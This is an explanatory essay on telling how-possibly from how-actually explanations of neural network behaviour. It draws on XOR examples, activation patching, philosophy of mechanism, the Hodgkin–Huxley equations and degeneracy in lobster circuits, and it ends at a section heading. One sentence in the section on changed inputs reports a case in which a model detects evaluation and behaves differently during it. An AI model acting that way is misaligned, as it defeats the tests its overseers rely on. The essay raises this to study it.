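# Telling how-actually from how-possibly explanations of neural network behaviour

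## The question and the basic ideas needed to follow it

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights, which training adjusts automatically. Nobody writes down the algorithm, so researchers have to work out afterwards how a trained network reaches its answers. In mechanistic interpretability, they try to do this by examining and altering the computation inside the network. The terms "how-possibly" and "how-actually" come from the philosophy of science, where a mechanism is a set of parts whose organised activities produce a behaviour. A how-possibly explanation describes a mechanism that would produce the behaviour, without sufficient evidence that the network uses it. A how-actually explanation describes the mechanism that does produce the behaviour.

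A very small function is enough to show the difference. XOR ("exclusive or") takes two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Algorithm A computes p = a OR b and q = a AND b, then outputs p AND NOT q, which is 1 when at least one input is 1 but not both. Algorithm B computes r = a AND NOT b and s = b AND NOT a, then outputs r OR s, which is 1 when only a is 1 or only b is 1.

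| a | b | p | q | Output of A | r | s | Output of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The table covers every possible input, and the outputs agree in every row. So someone who sees only inputs and outputs can't tell which algorithm a device contains, even after seeing all of its behaviour.

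Suppose the experimenter can now look inside the device and finds two internal units, but doesn't know which unit carries which value. She runs the device on the input (0,1) and records the value of each unit. Then she runs it on (1,0), but overwrites one unit with the value it had on (0,1). If the device runs algorithm A, the output doesn't change whichever unit she picks, because p is 1 and q is 0 on both inputs. If it runs algorithm B, overwriting the unit that carries r changes that unit from 1 to 0. Both units are then 0, so the output falls from 1 to 0. An experiment like this, for which rival explanations predict different results, is called a discriminating test.

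Many interventions can't distinguish the two algorithms. Suppose she runs the device on (1,0) and switches off each unit in turn by setting it to 0. Under algorithm A, switching off p changes the output from 1 to 0, and switching off q does nothing. Under algorithm B, the same is true of r and s respectively, so either way she finds one unit that matters and one that doesn't. Repeating the test on (1,1) does distinguish them. Under A, switching off q changes the output from 0 to 1, while under B both units are already at 0, so switching them off changes nothing.

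### Evidence that leaves the odds where they were

Bayes's rule gives an exact way to put this. For two explanations and some data,

odds after the data = odds before the data × P(data | A) / P(data | B).

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. Both algorithms predict the four rows of the truth table with certainty, so the ratio is 1, and someone who began by thinking A twice as likely as B should still think so afterwards. Repeating the table doesn't change the odds, however many times she runs it. Switching units off on (1,0) doesn't change them either if she notes only that one unit mattered. In a device without noise, the overwriting experiment decides between A and B in at most two attempts, one per unit. It does not rule out some algorithm C that nobody has thought of, because a likelihood ratio compares only explanations that someone has proposed.

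When systems are noisy, evidence about which mechanism produced the behaviour accumulates over trials. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two such systems: a recurrent network, whose four units feed back into one another, and a chain in which signals travel only forwards. If an experimenter sets the input and reads the output two time steps later, both systems give the same output probabilities, so the logarithm of the likelihood ratio stays at zero after any number of trials. Recording a single interior unit as well brings the expected odds to 20 to 1 in about 17 trials, and recording all four units does so in about four. The match holds at that delay, and the paper notes that a different recording or an intervention would break it. "Same behaviour" always means the same behaviour on some stated inputs and measurements.

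### The parts of a network

A neuron in an artificial network takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. The result is the neuron's activation. Researchers also use the word for any intermediate value, or list of values, that the network computes on a particular input. Once training ends, the weights stay fixed while the activations vary with the input. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer after the first works on what earlier layers produced.

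Most current language models are transformers, a design with some further parts. A transformer handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a running list of numbers, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the work of one layer in two steps (leaving out a rescaling operation):

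h′ = h + Attn(h)

new h = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h is the residual stream as it enters the layer, and Attn is a set of attention heads. For every token, each head calculates how much information to take from each earlier token, then copies that information over. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a block of ordinary neurons that transforms the stream at each token separately. At the end, the network converts the stream into a score, or logit, for every possible next token.

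Each layer only adds to the stream, so the final stream equals the starting values plus everything the heads and MLP blocks have written. This makes transformers convenient to analyse piece by piece, but what a late head writes depends on what earlier ones wrote, so deleting one term from the sum may change others. Here, a component is any part that can be studied separately, such as a neuron, a head or a layer.

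Single neurons are awkward units of explanation because many respond to several unrelated things, so researchers often look for features instead. A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that the network represents, often as a direction in its activations. The further the activations lie along that direction, the more strongly the property is present. Finding such a direction does not show that the property plays a part in the behaviour, even if an observer can read it out perfectly. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) separates information that an observer can read out of a network from information that the network's later stages use.

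A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that a researcher claims carries out a given behaviour. In the standard example, a language model given the repeating sequence A B C A B tends to predict C. Barez and colleagues recount that in small transformers, one attention head writes information about each token into the position after it, so the position of C carries a trace of B. When the network reaches the second B, a later head attends to the position with that trace and raises the score of the token there, which is C. Researchers call this later head an induction head.

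A circuit describes a mechanism, so it can be wrong or incomplete. How complete it has to be depends partly on how "mechanism" is defined. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, found that researchers use "mechanistic" for anything from a claim about causes to any inspection of a model's internals. In the causal sense, a mechanism is a function that turns some variables (the causes) into others (the effects). A stricter version of this definition requires the whole path from input to output. An account of induction heads doesn't meet this standard, because it doesn't cover how the network recognises a repeating pattern.

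### Ablation and activation patching

The two interventions in the XOR device are called ablation and activation patching. Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero, to its average over many inputs, or to a value from another input. Activation patching replaces a component's activation on one input with its activation on another and measures the change in output.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain activation patching with an example about factual recall. A model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", and the experimenter wants to know which components handle the landmark. She first runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations. She then runs it on the Colosseum sentence, replacing one component's activation with the saved one, and checks how far the scores move from "Rome" towards "Paris".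 She repeats this for each component of interest.

The choice of the second sentence determines what the experiment tests. The model's activations on the Colosseum sentence reflect the landmark, but also that the text is English and that it states a fact about a place. An ablated component might matter for any of these. The two sentences differ only in the landmark, so the patch traces only that difference. Patching from an Italian version would trace the language instead. The drawback is that a component with the same activations on both sentences will show no effect, even if it is essential.

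As a formula, the effect of patching a set of components S on input x is

effect of S on x = M(normal run on x) − M(run on x with S replaced),

where M is some single number taken from the output, for instance the score of "Rome" minus the score of "Paris". The experimenter can copy in either direction. Copying from a run where the behaviour occurs into one where it doesn't tests whether the patched activations are enough to restore it. Copying the other way tests whether the behaviour needs them. The answers can differ for the same component.

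A large effect shows that a component is causally relevant, but Hu and colleagues warn that the same effect may fit several accounts of what the component does. In the XOR device, for example, switching off a unit on the input (1,0) gave identical results for units doing quite different jobs. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls for a pattern of results. Patching should restore the behaviour, ablation should destroy it, a simpler replacement for the circuit should preserve it, and the effect should carry over to new examples.

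### Three situations that are easy to confuse

When someone reports several explanations for one behaviour, the right response depends on whether the explanations describe several mechanisms in one network, the same mechanism in different ways, or several networks that differ.

A model may use several mechanisms at once. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) studies how language models answer questions about lists such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea". Earlier work had proposed a positional mechanism, in which the model finds the place in the list that the question concerns, then fetches the item there. The paper adds a lexical mechanism, which finds the item through the name it goes with, and a reflexive one, which uses a direct pointer to the answer. To separate the three, the researchers wrote a second list in which Ann comes second and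 loves pie, asked about Ann, and patched the activations into a run on the original list with a question about Tim. The patched model should answer "jam" (second place) if it uses the positional mechanism, "ale" (Ann's drink in the original list) if it uses the lexical one, and "pie" if it uses the reflexive one. Without the patch, the answer is "tea".

All three mechanisms appeared in all nine models tested, in proportions that depended on position in the list. In lists of twenty, one of Google's Gemma 2 models relied on the positional mechanism at the two ends, but in the middle that mechanism accounted for only about 20% of its answers. The how-actually explanation therefore has to include all three mechanisms and how they combine.

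Circuits with different connections can describe the same mechanism, though many researchers would read the differences as a sign of different mechanisms. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, ran an automated search for circuits on a plain copying task in five models of the Pythia family. They varied only how common the tokens were and obtained 75 circuits. Circuits for rare and common tokens had visibly different connections, but connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. Even repeated searches on the same kind of token returned different circuits, so the variety came largely from the search.

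A check on the method makes this more believable. The researchers also trained small transformers to follow either of two rules depending on a cue. They confirmed by ablation that the rules used different components in six of the networks, and their procedure detected the difference. But the procedure compares connections between whole components, so it could have missed cases where different parts of the same component did different work.

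Descriptions may also differ because they are at different levels, as when one person describes XOR in terms of logic gates and another in terms of a network's weights. Such descriptions don't compete. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) call explanations "incompatible" only if they share a goal and a way of simplifying but name different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. A single small network trained on XOR yielded tens of thousands of explanations that passed the field's usual tests, and most of them were incompatible in this sense.

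Networks that perform the same task equally well can use different mechanisms. He and colleagues trained 30 small recurrent networks to track whether the number of 1s in a sequence is odd or even, which is XOR applied repeatedly. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. The researchers then looked for the smallest set of units that could carry the running answer from one run to another in more than 90% of cases. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four. A similar test was applied to three language models of one family that recall capital cities almost without error. The middle-sized model needed two attention heads, and the smaller and larger models needed three. The networks therefore store and route the answer differently, but their algorithms may or may not differ, because two units and three units might implement the same steps.

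### Why the mechanism matters when inputs change

XOR has only four possible inputs, so researchers can test them all. A language model has too many possible inputs for that, so researchers only ever observe its behaviour on a sample. Two mechanisms that produce the same outputs on that sample may produce different outputs on other inputs.

In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small transformers to turn statements into questions, using only examples on which two rules agree. The linear rule moves the first auxiliary verb, while the hierarchical rule, which is correct in English, moves the main auxiliary. Both turn "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" They disagree on "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". The linear rule gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?", and the hierarchical rule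 gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?"

Every network scored 100% on new sentences of the familiar kind. On sentences that separate the rules, each training run that settled ended at either 100% or 0%. With some mixtures of training data, both outcomes occurred in runs that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes chance choices such as the starting weights. Other runs never settled and swung between the rules during training. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) reports a similar split. When particular tokens always filled particular roles in training, networks with a small vocabulary failed once the researchers reversed those roles, but networks with a larger vocabulary did not.

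In these studies, behaviour eventually distinguished the candidates because the researchers knew both rules in advance and could write sentences for which the rules gave different answers. With a deployed model, perhaps no one has thought of the rival rule or knows which inputs would reveal it. Barez and colleagues raise a harder case, in which a model detects that it is being evaluated and behaves differently during the evaluation. The test then lacks the inputs that would distinguish a safe mechanism from an unsafe one.

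## How philosophers draw the distinction

*Models and Explanation* (Bokulich 2017) traces the term "how-possibly explanation" to William Dray, who introduced it in the philosophy of history in the 1950s as a rival to Carl Hempel's account of explanation. On Hempel's account, to explain an event is to deduce it from general laws and the conditions beforehand, so a good explanation shows why the event had to happen. Dray called this a why-necessarily explanation and thought that people often want something else. Suppose an army turns up a hundred miles from where it camped the night before. A historian who points out that a railway joined the two places has shown how the army could have got there, but not that it took the train. For Dray the explanation is still complete, because it resolves the puzzle of how a seemingly impossible move could have happened.

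Writing about evolution in 1990, Robert Brandon treated how-possibly explanations as unfinished explanations that rest on conjectured conditions and gradually become how-actually explanations as evidence for those conditions comes in. Pearson (2018), in *How-Possibly Explanation in Biology*, lists what Brandon required of a complete explanation of a trait as an adaptation: evidence that selection acted on it, an ecological reason why, evidence that it is heritable, information about population structure, and a record of which forms came first. An explanation with only some of these remains a how-possibly explanation.

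Dray and Brandon would judge the same piece of interpretability work differently. If a researcher set the weights of a small transformer by hand so that it added numbers, Dray would say she had fully explained how a transformer could add. Brandon would say she had a hypothesis about how trained transformers add, but no evidence for it yet.

Patrick Forber returned to something like Dray's position in 2010. As Pearson describes it, Forber separates purely formal models from conjectures about a particular case. A model in population genetics may show that a gene can reach some frequency under certain assumptions, and the explanation is then complete because the model has nothing more to show. A conjecture about how the gene spread through one real population draws on facts about that population and stays speculative until someone tests it.

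Pearson thinks this is too narrow, since it lets only formal models count as complete. He points out that some people who ask for an explanation want a set of factors sufficient to account for the event, with evidence for each, while others want to know whether a general approach to explaining it is sensible. He compares the second case to investing, where an aggressive strategy can be right for someone who wants high returns and tolerates losses, even if the shares she picks do badly. By the same reasoning, a circuit proposed for a toy network might show that looking for circuits is worthwhile, even if that circuit turns out to be wrong.

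*Three Strategies for Salvaging Epistemic Value in Deep Neural Network Modeling* (Verreault-Julien, 2023) gives the full form of each claim, which removes much of this disagreement. A how-actually explanation has the form "p because q". A how-possibly explanation has the form "possibly (p because q)", which can be true when "p because q" is false. Dray can therefore be right that the claim about possibility is complete even if, as Brandon holds, the claim about what happened is not.

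"Possibly" often means only that nothing known rules the explanation out. In early 2021, some people developed unusual blood clots after receiving AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine, and doctors did not know whether the cause was the virus used to carry the vaccine, an additive or the production process. Later work pointed to the carrier virus. Verreault-Julien argues from such cases that, awkwardly, the less someone knows, the more how-possibly explanations she has. A long list of candidate mechanisms for a network's behaviour may likewise mostly reflect how few experiments anyone has done.

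### Craver on when a model explains

The philosopher of neuroscience Carl Craver gave the distinction the form that best fits neural networks. *When mechanistic models explain* (2006) starts with what he calls phenomenal models, which reproduce a behaviour without describing what produces it. Ptolemy's circles upon circles predict where the planets will appear in the night sky, but they don't explain why the planets move. Similarly, the truth table for XOR predicts every output of an XOR device but doesn't describe its internal workings.

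Models that do describe a mechanism vary in how complete they are. Craver calls an incomplete one a sketch. Its gaps can be visible, as with a box marked "?", or masked by what he calls filler terms, such as "encode", "process", "inhibit" and "represent". These words are harmless as placeholders, but they give an illusion of understanding once people forget that they stand for an unknown process. Interpretability research uses many such terms. For example, "This head represents the subject of the sentence" may be a useful finding, but it leaves open what the head does.

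The other extreme is a description of every relevant part and activity. Craver thinks that few models come close to this, and that one that did would be too unwieldy to learn from. Neural networks are unusual because researchers have every weight from the start. Millière and Buckner (2024) note in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that one could write out a language model as a single enormous mathematical function, but that this would not explain its behaviour in any particular context. They call attempts to settle what a model can do by observing that it only predicts tokens or multiplies matrices the "re-description fallacy".

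Models also vary in how well they match the real mechanism. A how-possibly model is a loosely constrained conjecture, and its author may not know whether the parts it describes exist. For example, two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can be used to multiply numbers, but most people don't multiply that way. A how-plausibly model is more or less consistent with what is known about the mechanism's parts, their activities and their organisation. A how-actually model describes the parts, activities and organisation that the mechanism really has.

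Completeness and correctness are different properties of a model, since a sketch can be correct as far as it goes and a model with hundreds of details can get them all wrong. Craver does not fully separate the two, because he requires a how-actually model to get the details of the mechanism right. Bokulich objects that what matters is whether the mechanism in the model is the one operating in nature, not how much detail the model gives. Her version of the distinction is more useful for neural networks, where details are easy to obtain.

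### The Hodgkin–Huxley equations

Craver's main example is the action potential, the brief voltage spike that travels along a nerve cell. At rest, the inside of the cell is about 60 to 70 millivolts negative relative to the outside. During a spike, sodium and potassium ions cross the membrane, and the voltage rises to roughly +35 millivolts before falling back. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published an equation for the total current I across the membrane of a squid's giant nerve fibre:

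I = C dV/dt + G_K n⁴(V − V_K) + G_Na m³h(V − V_Na) + G_l(V − V_l)

V is the voltage, measured from its resting value. The first term is the current that charges the membrane, and the other three are the currents carried by potassium, sodium and other ions. Each G is a maximum conductance, which is the greatest ease with which those ions can cross the membrane. Each bracket is the difference between the voltage and the level at which that ion would stop flowing. The variables n, m and h lie between 0 and 1, change with voltage and time, and determine what fraction of the maximum conductance is reached.

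The powers suggest a mechanism. Catacuzzeno and Franciolini (2022), in *The 70‐year search for the voltage‐sensing mechanism of ion channels*, explain the reasoning for potassium. When an experimenter raises the voltage and holds it there, the conductance climbs slowly at first, then faster, then levels off. When she lowers the voltage again, the conductance falls exponentially. Suppose that four charged particles in the membrane must all be in an open position before potassium can pass, and that each is there with probability n, independently of the others. The chance that all four are in place is n⁴. If each particle switches between two positions at fixed rates, then after the voltage rises

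n = n∞(1 − e^(−t/τ)),

where n∞ is the final level and τ sets the speed. Raising this to the fourth power gives the slow start, because potassium has to wait for the last particle. When the voltage drops, n shrinks as e^(−t/τ) and n⁴ as e^(−4t/τ), which is a plain exponential, because a single departing particle is enough to close the way. For sodium, m³h corresponds to three particles that open the way and one that can block it.

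The equation reproduced the spike's shape, size, threshold and speed along the fibre, the period afterwards when the cell is harder to excite, and more. Yet Hodgkin and Huxley wrote that "the success of the equations is no evidence in favour of the mechanism" they had in mind. Craver shows that they had reasons for this caution. They expected equations of a very different form to fit about as well. They could have described sodium with one variable, but used two because that made the curves easier to fit. Their earlier idea, that carriers ferried the ions across, had failed to fit the data, and this convinced them that they could learn only the general class of mechanism from electrical measurements alone. By Bayes's rule, a good fit favours the particles only over mechanisms that would have fitted worse.

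In the 1960s, Bertil Hille and Clay Armstrong argued that the ions pass through gated protein pores, which they called channels. The idea was still so speculative that, Hille recalled, prominent scientists at Biophysical Society meetings would ask anyone who used the word "channel" to declare that it had no mechanistic implications.

Hodgkin and Huxley's proposal that charges move inside the membrane when the voltage changes could be tested separately, because this movement would itself be a tiny current, distinct from the current of ions passing through. Researchers first recorded these gating currents more than twenty years after the equations appeared. To isolate the one for sodium, Armstrong and Francisco Bezanilla removed the sodium outside the fibre and added tetrodotoxin, a poison that blocks sodium channels. They found the current, so Hodgkin and Huxley were right that charges move,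 but its shape and timing showed that they were wrong about how. Particles with only two positions should give a current that jumps up at once and decays along a single exponential, but the real current rose gradually and decayed in several stages. The two-position model also implies that, as the channels close, the gating current and the sodium current should decay at rates that differ by a factor of three, but they decayed at similar rates.

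In 1984 other researchers worked out the sequence of the electric eel's sodium channel. The channel has four similar sections, each with a segment that carries four to seven positive charges. When researchers replaced some of these charges with neutral or negative ones, the channel became less sensitive to voltage, as expected if the segment senses voltage.

Potassium channels turned out to have four subunits, which matches the fourth power of n in Hodgkin and Huxley's 1952 model. Catacuzzeno and Franciolini call this a remarkable prediction, while Craver calls such matches fortuitous. Craver has the better case on the evidence, because nothing known in 1952 could have shown which parts of the model's physical picture would later be confirmed.

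### Craver's checklist, applied to a network

Craver uses this history to draw up a checklist for telling how-possibly from how-actually explanations. He wrote it for biology, but each item suggests a test for a neural network. An induction head predicts C after A B C A B by finding what followed the earlier B. A different mechanism could also produce C by copying whatever stands three places before the token to be predicted.

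Craver first requires a full description of the behaviour, including when it fails and how it varies. The table shows where the two mechanisms behave differently, with letters standing for arbitrary tokens.

| Condition | Text so far | Scores raised by an induction head | Score raised by fixed-distance copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | A B C A B | C | C |
| Inhibiting (no earlier B) | A X C A B | None | C |
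| Modulating (a longer gap) | A B C X Y A B | C | Y |
| By-product (a second candidate) | B D A B C A B | C and D | C |

An inhibiting condition should stop the behaviour, as tetrodotoxin stops the action potential. A modulating condition should change it in a predictable way. By-products are side effects that don't contribute to the behaviour, and Craver counts the gating current as one. If the network outputs C in the last row, the raised score of D doesn't affect the answer, but it is evidence about how the network reached it.

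Craver also includes non-standard conditions, which never arise in normal life. Hodgkin and Huxley held their nerve fibres at fixed voltages that do not occur in a living squid. The equivalent for a network is an activation that no text would produce. For example, an experimenter could move the trace of B that the earlier head leaves at the position of C to the position of the first A. The induction head should then attend to A and raise A's score, while fixed-distance copying should be unaffected.

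The next items concern whether the parts are real. A real part has a stable set of properties, so the head should do the same job on many texts beyond those where the experimenter found it. Independent methods should also detect the part. Biologists have purified sodium channels, mutated them, recorded from them one at a time and seen them under an electron microscope. For an attention head, a researcher can examine the weights, observe where the head attends and patch its activations. Agreement between methods is stronger evidence when they have different weaknesses, so an ablation combined with an examination of the weights is better evidence than two kinds of ablation.

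This matters especially for features found with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks trained to rewrite activations as combinations of a few features at a time. Hu and colleagues point out that other sets of features are possible, so the features are underdetermined as mechanisms. A feature that turns up in only one autoencoder hasn't yet passed Craver's test.

We should also be able to use a real part to change other things. If the trace of B directs the later head's attention, altering the trace should shift that attention. Craver applies the same standard to activities, holding that one thing acts on another only if manipulating the first changes the second. A falling barometer predicts a storm but does not act on the weather, because pushing its needle down does not cause a storm.

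The part must perform its role under the conditions the explanation covers. For a claim about ordinary text, the researcher should check that the attention head is active on unaltered text, especially because researchers disagree about whether patching can activate normally dormant pathways.

Craver recommends experiments in both directions to show that the part is relevant. The researcher ablates the head and checks whether the copying stops, then supplies repeated text and checks whether the head becomes active. Being able to read information out of the head doesn't show that the network uses it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with the right equipment might work out the word from the ripples, even though the pond makes no use of the word.

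Finally, the parts must be organised as claimed. To test this, a researcher can leave both heads running and remove the earlier head's contribution only from the later head's input. If the copying continues unchanged, the proposed connection is wrong or is not the only route.

A study of curve detection in the image classifier InceptionV1 covered several of these items. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, present it as a model for investigating networks as biologists investigate organisms. Chris Olah and his colleagues generated the image that most excites each neuron, grouped the neurons by what they responded to, and traced the weights back from the curve detectors towards the input. They found a circuit of about 50,000 parameters over five layers, in which simple edge detectors feed line detectors, and lines combine into curves. The neurons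 might have learned only a limited set of curved objects, so the researchers tested them with artificial curves. The neurons responded whatever the fill or colour. One of the team then used the description of the circuit to set the weights of an empty network by hand, and its responses closely resembled those of the original.

Kästner and Crook regard the hand-built circuit as a severe test, one that a false description would probably have failed. Whether it was severe depends on how many false descriptions would also have passed, and Méloux and colleagues' XOR network suggests there may be a great many. The case for a how-actually explanation is stronger because the team took the circuit's structure from the trained weights and had already excluded a specific rival. If the circuit had only matched the trained network's responses, it would be a how-possibly explanation, like the hand-built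 transformer that adds.

### Does an explanation have to be uniquely true?

The checklist depends on there being one real mechanism to find. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) give the fullest defence of this realist view for neural networks in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful, on a given set of inputs, to the extent that the intermediate values it assigns to each layer match the network's activations there. Both XOR algorithms are behaviourally faithful to either device, but only one matches what happens inside it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that each trained network that generalises contains a unique "ur-explanation", an idealised account of its behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned, and that researchers are trying to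 recover it.

Their argument adapts a well-known one from the philosophy of science, that the success of scientific theories would be a miracle if the theories were far from the truth. They first apply it to the network, which predicts new cases so well that its internal representations probably correspond to something in the world. They then apply it to the researcher's explanation. If the explanation predicts the activations at every layer, and the activations behave as representations should when someone intervenes on them, it would be a strange coincidence for the explanation to be badly wrong.

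This is a good reason to believe that a successful explanation is roughly right, but a poor one for uniqueness, since several rough explanations might succeed equally well. Ayonrinde and Jaburi supply an example themselves. In *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), they report that two research teams studied the same algorithmic task and arrived at apparently valid explanations of the same model, with mechanisms that contradict each other. They propose choosing between such rivals by qualities that tend to go with truth, above all simplicity, success on new data and being hard to vary. An explanation E is hard to vary if small changes to it only lower

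log(accuracy of E) − complexity of E.

A function can have many such peaks, so this helps to rank explanations but doesn't guarantee that only one will remain. The realist can answer that contradictory mechanisms can't both be at work in the same place, whatever the available evidence shows. The history of the sodium channel supports this answer. The equations fitted the data very well even though the mechanism behind them was partly wrong, and people found the error once they could measure the gating itself.

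A pragmatist would drop the demand for truth and ask only for prediction and control. Craver himself defends mechanistic explanations because they give more control, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) counts support for intervention among their main virtues. If a false model gives the same control, it is hard to say what it lacks. Bokulich argues that some fictions do explain. According to wave optics, light rays don't exist, yet physicists use them to explain why buildings cast sharp shadows. This works because the rays capture how the shadow would change if the building or the sun were elsewhere. Even incompatible accounts can be useful together. *Two scientific perspectives on nerve signal propagation* argues this for research on the nerve signal, where the Hodgkin–Huxley model belongs to one of the two traditions.

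But Bokulich also requires a justification that specifies where the fiction can be trusted. Wave optics provides that justification for the fiction of light rays. Interpretability has no comparable theory, and according to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), its researchers do not yet share a formal definition of a mechanistic description. Without a theory that specifies where an explanation can be trusted, being able to control a model on familiar inputs is weak evidence of being able to control it on unfamiliar ones. Kästner and Crook give the example of CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. When researchers stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests would not have predicted this mistake, but it made sense once researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and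 to its written name.

The best model for predicting a phenomenon can also differ from the best model for explaining it. Bokulich describes how scientists who study landscapes use very simple models to explain why some rivers split into braided channels, and detailed simulations of the water to predict what a particular river will do. The simulations predict better but give little insight into why the pattern forms. A pragmatist can accept this and ask for prediction over a wider range, but the wider the range, the more her requirement resembles the realist's.

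On a third view, the right explanation is an abstract one that many different systems share. Bokulich's example is tiger bush, the striped vegetation of dry regions such as south-west Niger, which forms with many kinds of plant and soil. She finds that the more abstractly scientists describe the mechanism, the easier it is to establish that it is the actual one, while detailed versions tend to remain how-possibly explanations. Lauren Ross makes a similar case about nerve cells. Certain cells in rats, crustaceans and humans differ at the molecular level but respond to stimulation in the same way, and mathematicians can reduce the detailed models of all of them to one simple model. A description of the molecules in the rat cell wouldn't explain why the crustacean cell behaves the same way. Whole circuits in animals can also differ and still produce the same output. For artificial networks,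 *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) examines when different networks share an interpretation. It also describes causal abstraction, which requires an algorithm and a network to respond to matching interventions in matching ways, as too strict to handle partial explanations easily.

Cameron Buckner, replying to similar arguments about models of the mind, holds that an abstract model either sketches a mechanism that someone could fill in or can be used to answer fewer questions about what would happen if things were different. Craver accepts that explanations can leave out detail, but he objects that the Hodgkin–Huxley equations were meant to explain the timing of the spike, among other things, and do not specify the process that the timing depends on.

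How much an explanation can leave out therefore depends on the question. The thirty parity networks in He and colleagues' study all carry a running answer forward, and that abstract description helps to explain why all thirty get the task right. But an engineer can't use it to work out how many units she must overwrite to change the answer, because that number varied from network to network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly argue that the precision needed depends on the purpose, since a rough explanation may be enough for monitoring or steering a model, while a guarantee about a safety-critical system may need a much more precise one.

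## Different circuits with the same output in animals

Biologists use the term degeneracy when structurally different parts or circuits produce the same output. The standard example is the genetic code, in which several three-letter sequences specify the same amino acid. Bernard (2023), in *Brain's Best Kept Secret*, credits the biologist Gerald Edelman with demonstrating degeneracy in the immune system and proposing that it is general in living things. Edelman and his colleague Joseph Gally distinguished it from redundancy, where the parts are copies of one another. *Network, degeneracy and bow tie*, a paper on the immune system, compares redundancy to a boat with twin engines and degeneracy to a boat with both sails and oars.

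This difference affects what an explanation has to settle. The boat moves in the same way whichever of the twin engines is running, so the only open question is which engine it is. With sails and oars, the open question is how the boat moves, and someone can test this by seeing whether it keeps moving when the wind drops.

Degeneracy can exist within one animal, when different mechanisms can do the same job, or between animals, when two individuals do the same thing with differently tuned circuits. Neuroscientists have studied the second kind closely in a small group of neurons that drives part of the stomach in lobsters and crabs.

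### Twenty million simulated circuits

These neurons produce the pyloric rhythm, in which three types of cell fire bursts in a fixed order: pyloric dilator (PD), lateral pyloric (LP), then pyloric (PY). The PD cells are electrically coupled to a pacemaker neuron that bursts on its own. The synapses between the cell types are all inhibitory, so LP and PY fire when the inhibition on them weakens.

In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder investigated how precisely an animal has to set the properties of this circuit to get the rhythm. Their model had three cells, with the pacemaker and the PD neurons merged into one, and seven synapses. They used five versions of the PD cell, five of LP and six of PY, each with a different mix of ion channels. Synapse strengths ran from 0, which means no connection, to 100 nanosiemens (nS), which is enough to hold the receiving cell near a fixed voltage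 while the input lasts. The three synapses onto PY had six possible strengths and the other four had five, so the number of possible circuits was

(5 × 5 × 6) × (5⁴ × 6³) = 150 × 135,000 = 20,250,000.

They simulated all of them and then applied two filters. The looser one required the cells to burst in the right order, with a pause after PD. The stricter one required 15 features of the rhythm, such as its period and the length of each burst, to fall within two standard deviations of their averages in recordings from 99 lobsters.

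| Requirement | Circuits that met it | Share of all circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Right order of bursts | 4,047,375 | 20% |
| All 15 features in the lobsters' range | 452,516 | 2.2% |

All 150 combinations of cells appear among the 452,516 circuits that passed the stricter filter, and six of the seven synapses take every strength tested. Two of these circuits have nearly identical output, although every conductance the researchers plotted for them differs at least threefold. Most synapses still varied in strength over the full range when the researchers required a closer match in output. They picked one circuit with a medium-speed rhythm and found 633 others within 10% of it on all 15 features.

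The exception was the synapse from LP to PY. It exceeded 3 nS in only 0.1% of the circuits that passed the stricter filter, and never exceeded 30 nS. This synapse is also weak in real lobsters. Someone who knew only the rhythm could therefore have inferred that this synapse had to be weak, but could have inferred very little about the strength of the other six. The rhythm's speed also provided some information about the pacemaker cell, because fast, medium and slow circuits contained different versions of it.

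The other six synapses couldn't take just any combination of values either, since almost 98% of the circuits failed the stricter filter. Whether a given strength works depends on the rest of the circuit, so averages can be misleading. Bernard imagines an imprecise machine for finding the square root of 4 that returns values near 2 half the time and near −2 the other half. The average is close to 0, which is not a root of 4. Similarly, the average of many working circuits may describe a circuit that no animal has and that wouldn't work.

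The model is simplified in that it leaves out two types of cell and treats each neuron as a single point, but real animals vary as well. Marder (2018) reported in a conference lecture, *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance*, that many of the parameters that matter to this group of neurons differ two- to sixfold in experiments.

### Disturbances that expose the differences

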